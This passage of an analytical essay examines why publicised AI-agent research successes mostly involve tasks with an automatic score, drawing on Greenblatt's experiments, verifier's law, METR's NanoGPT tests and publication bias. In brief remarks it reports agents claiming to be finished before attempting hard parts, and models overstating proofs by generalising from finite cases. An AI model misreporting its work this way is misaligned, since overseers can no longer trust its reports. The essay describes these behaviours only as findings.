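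Pfister (2026) claims more broadly in *ScientistTwo* that, given a problem by a person, the system designs and tests new methods that consistently outperform the best human ones, and that its papers receive higher ratings than human papers. The performance results are stronger evidence than the ratings, which come from AI reviewers. In ResearchArena, AI reviewers gave too much credit to papers written by agents.

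Ha (2026) also builds systems for automated research but is more cautious, writing in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous agents have a "limited ideation radius" and search by "myopic hill-climbing". The system described in the paper can work alone or with people, and its only paper accepted for publication, at the ALIFE 2026 conference, came from working with people.

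## Why public successes so often have an independent score

Most of the successes described so far came with a timer, a test suite, an exact formula or a proof checker. Agents may be better at such tasks. But people also choose which tasks to give agents and which results to publish, and those choices could produce the same pattern even if agents were equally good at all tasks.

### Practice in training, correction at work

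Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) that the difference in ability is real. Easy checking, he writes, "helps at two levels". An AI company can use the check in reinforcement learning to give the model a lot of practice, and an agent can use it later, on a new task, to find and fix its own mistakes. Typically, the agent writes a set of tests and then spends a long time improving its program against them. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a failing test reveals it.

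Some tasks offer only the first of these benefits. In competition mathematics, for example, developers have an answer key during training, but the model has none when it works on a new problem. A programming task that comes with its own tests offers both. Kim draws the same distinction in *Rethinking verifiability*. Greenblatt has the impression that agents do much worse when they can't check their own work, and only a little worse still when developers can't check it either. If he is right, correcting mistakes during the work matters more than practice in training.

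Evidence for the effect of training is mostly about timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Because the index is built from benchmarks, it can't show whether models improved more slowly on tasks that are hard to check.

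### A twentyfold gap

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt estimates that this horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's task set. He had expected a ratio of about 4, and he thinks the true ratio could be well over 100. He puts the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's figure, so the horizon on the easily checked tasks would be 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary ones.

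Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 448* that METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range of one month to several years. Both horizons are uncertain. The longer one is a personal judgement based on a few projects, and Greenblatt had warned in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that METR's tasks might not measure horizons beyond about eight hours.

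The long horizon also applies only to success half the time. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt predicted a horizon of years to decades at 50% success, but one closer to hours or days at 90%. A reader of his post pointed out how odd this is. If an agent fails at a constant rate c per hour of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−ct), and the ratio of the two horizons is

ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6.

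An agent with a 50% success horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would then have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. Greenblatt's much larger gap implies that failures are concentrated in certain tasks. He agreed that some tasks have a part that is particularly hard for agents, often because it needs judgement or a new idea. Repeated checking doesn't help if the agent keeps proposing the wrong kind of solution.

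### What Greenblatt's agents achieved

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He wrote instructions for an hour or two, then left the agents to work almost alone. They completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code was poor in both, and the agents tended to say they were finished before trying anything difficult.

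He also gave agents an AI research task on which earlier work had left little room for improvement. They made only as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to slightly over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas, deciding which ones to pursue and dividing their time between them, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. They also lost time waiting for experiments, which better instructions might have prevented.

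The research task was also easy to check, so ease of checking can't explain why the software projects yielded at least ten times as much. The comparison is rough, because Greenblatt has not named the tasks and the human working times are his own estimates. But it suggests that a good score helps most when many ordinary improvements remain.

### Work that many people could share

One commenter on Greenblatt's post proposed a different explanation, that these tasks divide into small parts. To rebuild an existing program, a newcomer could pick one failing test, use the original to see what should happen, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing else had broken. A large team could finish the project this way even if each member stayed for only a few days. An agent can complete a year's work in the same way without needing the abilities of someone who could plan it.

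On this view, the right measure is how long each worker would need to stay. The commenter thought this might be a few days or a week for the projects Greenblatt described. The commenter also expected such a team, like agents, to write code that was hard to maintain and to make many mistakes where there were no tests.

Greenblatt largely accepted this. His software mostly works by dividing tasks, and he agreed that the horizon might be only a few days by the new measure. He added that he was not assuming unlimited labour, since the agents had to cost no more than the human work. He also expects agents to become unusually good at divided work, because they can absorb notes quickly and leave them for one another.

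The C compiler project supports the objection, because its agents got in one another's way once the remaining work was a single large task. But a test suite usually both divides the work and checks it, so a success with one doesn't show whether the division or the checking mattered. Algorithm-heavy programs and software that runs on many machines at once would make a better test. Greenblatt says both are harder to build step by step, though software can still test them. If agents did well on those too, checking would explain more of their success.

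What further training can achieve depends on why public successes so often have an independent score. If agents succeed mainly because the work divides easily, more practice on checkable tasks will help less with projects that one person has to understand as a whole.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turns the argument about training into a general rule that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He also says that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He names five properties that make a task easy to check. The table applies them to three tasks of the kinds discussed earlier and to Wei's example of something hard to check, the claim that a new diet is healthy.

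| Property | Packing circles | Five-minute training run | Lean proof | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the formal statement | Mostly |
| Fast to check | Yes | Five minutes | Seconds to hours | Years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | With enough processors | Yes | With enough volunteers |
| Little noise | Yes | Some noise | Yes | No |
| Graded score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

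People can improve a task's position in such a table by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. Karpathy similarly argued in November 2025 that a model can practise a task if developers can restart the task, run it many times efficiently and reward good attempts (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Wei's main example, AlphaEvolve, fits his rule poorly because it did not train its language models on the problems it solved. It used the score during the search, which is the second of Greenblatt's two levels.

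The word "solvable" also makes the rule hard to refute, since a defender can dismiss any easily checked task that AI fails at as unsolvable. Being able to check a solution may also help little in finding one, as in encryption. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that internet security depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. One such problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number. An attacker who guesses wrong can't tell whether to guess higher or lower next, so any successful attack has to come from better mathematics or faster computers.

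Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks that researchers have proposed were easy to check, and AI has since solved them. But he says that benchmarks lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely adopt tests that are hard to check, nearly all the tests AI has solved will be easy to check, whatever AI is good at.

It also isn't always clear whether a task is easy to check. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, but they can't tell whether it stores passwords safely or will keep working when traffic suddenly rises. Keles, a programmer whose writing Wei recommends, notes that the facts a machine checks depend on who chose them, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

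### The easiest improvements first

A further explanation is that agents collect the improvements within their reach and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The share of apples left is

λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H),

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples.

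Suppose that an agent can find only 30% of the possible improvements, that people find each improvement at a rate of 0.1 per $1,000, and that the agent finds the ones it can reach ten times as fast. For $1,000, the agent finds 19% of all the improvements and people find about 10%. For $4,000, the agent finds 29% and people find 33%. For $8,000, the agent finds 30% and people find 55%. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing.

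METR (2026) tested this pattern on the NanoGPT speedrun. It started six expensive agent runs from record 78 and compared their progress with that of human labour, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Spending went above $10,000, but the agents did better than people for the same money only up to budgets of between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR remeasured their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but only about 70% of the best models' changes seemed good enough for the project to accept.

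The estimate of the human cost comes from two interviews and a language model's estimates, so it could be badly wrong. METR says its agents probably wasted money on experiments, though it doubts that fixing this would change the result much. All six runs used the same independent score, and two achieved nothing, so the score can't have been enough to guarantee success.

The model only partly explains Greenblatt's contrasting results. In the model, people pick high and low apples at the same rate, so their earlier work doesn't change the proportion within an agent's reach. An agent can therefore contribute the equivalent of at most ln(1/(1 − λ))/r_H in human spending, or about $3,600 in the example, no matter how much people have already done. The agents achieved much less on the research task, so either a smaller share of its improvements must have been within their reach, or earlier agents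 must have taken the easy ones.

Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents are good at improving a solution in small steps and worse at finding better solutions far from where they started. This would explain a smaller share of the pattern. They also quote Tao, who says that AI tools for mathematics either succeed or fail and have been very bad at making partial progress.

### Which attempts the public hears about

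All these explanations assume that agents really do better when there is a score. The public record can't show this by itself. Among successes that people hear about, the ratio of those with a score (s) to those without (u) is

(nₛ/nᵤ) × (pₛ/pᵤ) × (rₛ/rᵤ),

where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success, and r is the chance that a success is published and believed. Only the middle term measures ability.

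Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks with an independent score and 1,000 without one, and succeed at 10% of each. If 80% of the scored successes become known but only 10% of the others do, the public hears of 80 successes with a score and 10 without. If people also try three times as many scored tasks, those numbers become 240 and 10. Agents would then seem to succeed almost only on tasks with an independent score, even though their success rate was the same on both kinds.

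A measured gain is easier to believe because anyone with the evaluator can repeat the measurement. Without such a measurement, evaluators can disagree about how much progress was made. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests AI models on open problems in theoretical science. Among the attempts by the model Kimi that evaluators did not consider solved, the share rated as more than trivial progress ranged from 56% to 90%, depending on the evaluator. The models also overstated their results, for example by checking a finite number of cases and claiming to have settled infinitely many.

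Checking such work can take nearly as much effort as doing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the research tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify, because a careful reader has to reconstruct the reasoning behind every step. Some good work by agents may therefore go unrecognised.

Failed attempts are even less visible. METR says that reporting on AI contributions to well-known optimisation problems "is biased towards successes". Reporting on the Erdős problems, a collection of hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has the same bias. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a public register of AI work on them doesn't record how many problems people tried. One project did give a total, reporting 13 results from 700 problems listed as open. These numbers don't give a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions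 that the AI found in existing literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open.

People also prefer ready-made problems. Of 50 open-problem results listed in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), 14 concern Erdős problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known methods. But AI also solved some important ones, including the unit distance conjecture, so the choice of problems doesn't fully explain these successes.

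Someone has to build an evaluator where none exists. Computer-use agents operate websites and programs, and it can be hard to check automatically whether they did what the user wanted. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that two earlier verifiers passed at least 45% and 22% of failed attempts. In the same 2026 study, an agent tried to build a better verifier. It reached 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, but it missed the design decisions that mattered most.

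Companies' records of their own agents have a similar bias. Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the work that OpenAI's researchers give to agents, so such records contain little evidence of how well agents would plan.

### Telling ability from publicity

A complete record of attempts could show whether agents are really better at tasks with an independent score. Researchers would choose a varied set of tasks before running any agents, have experts judge the results without knowing who produced them, and publish every outcome. Tasks with and without a score would need to take skilled people about the same time. If agents succeeded equally often on both, the public pattern would come from which problems people choose and which results they publish. If agents still did much better on the tasks with a score, the pattern would reflect a real difference in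 ability.

To find the cause, the researchers could let half the agents see the score while they worked and hide it from the rest. A large drop in performance without the score would support Greenblatt's view that agents succeed by correcting themselves. If the agents did just as well, training or the nature of the tasks would be the more likely cause.

The closest existing test covers only mathematical proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The researchers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help, and had at least two experts review each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was correct or needed only minor repairs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*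 reports that the best system got six or seven basically right.

The systems tested in First Proof had no score to improve, so agents can do research-level work without one. But First Proof included no comparable tasks with a score, and its problems all had known proofs of at most eight pages. The reviewers also found that the solutions often covered routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, an error that a proof checker would have exposed.

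First Proof tests only the ability to prove a given statement. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important, but have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do that.
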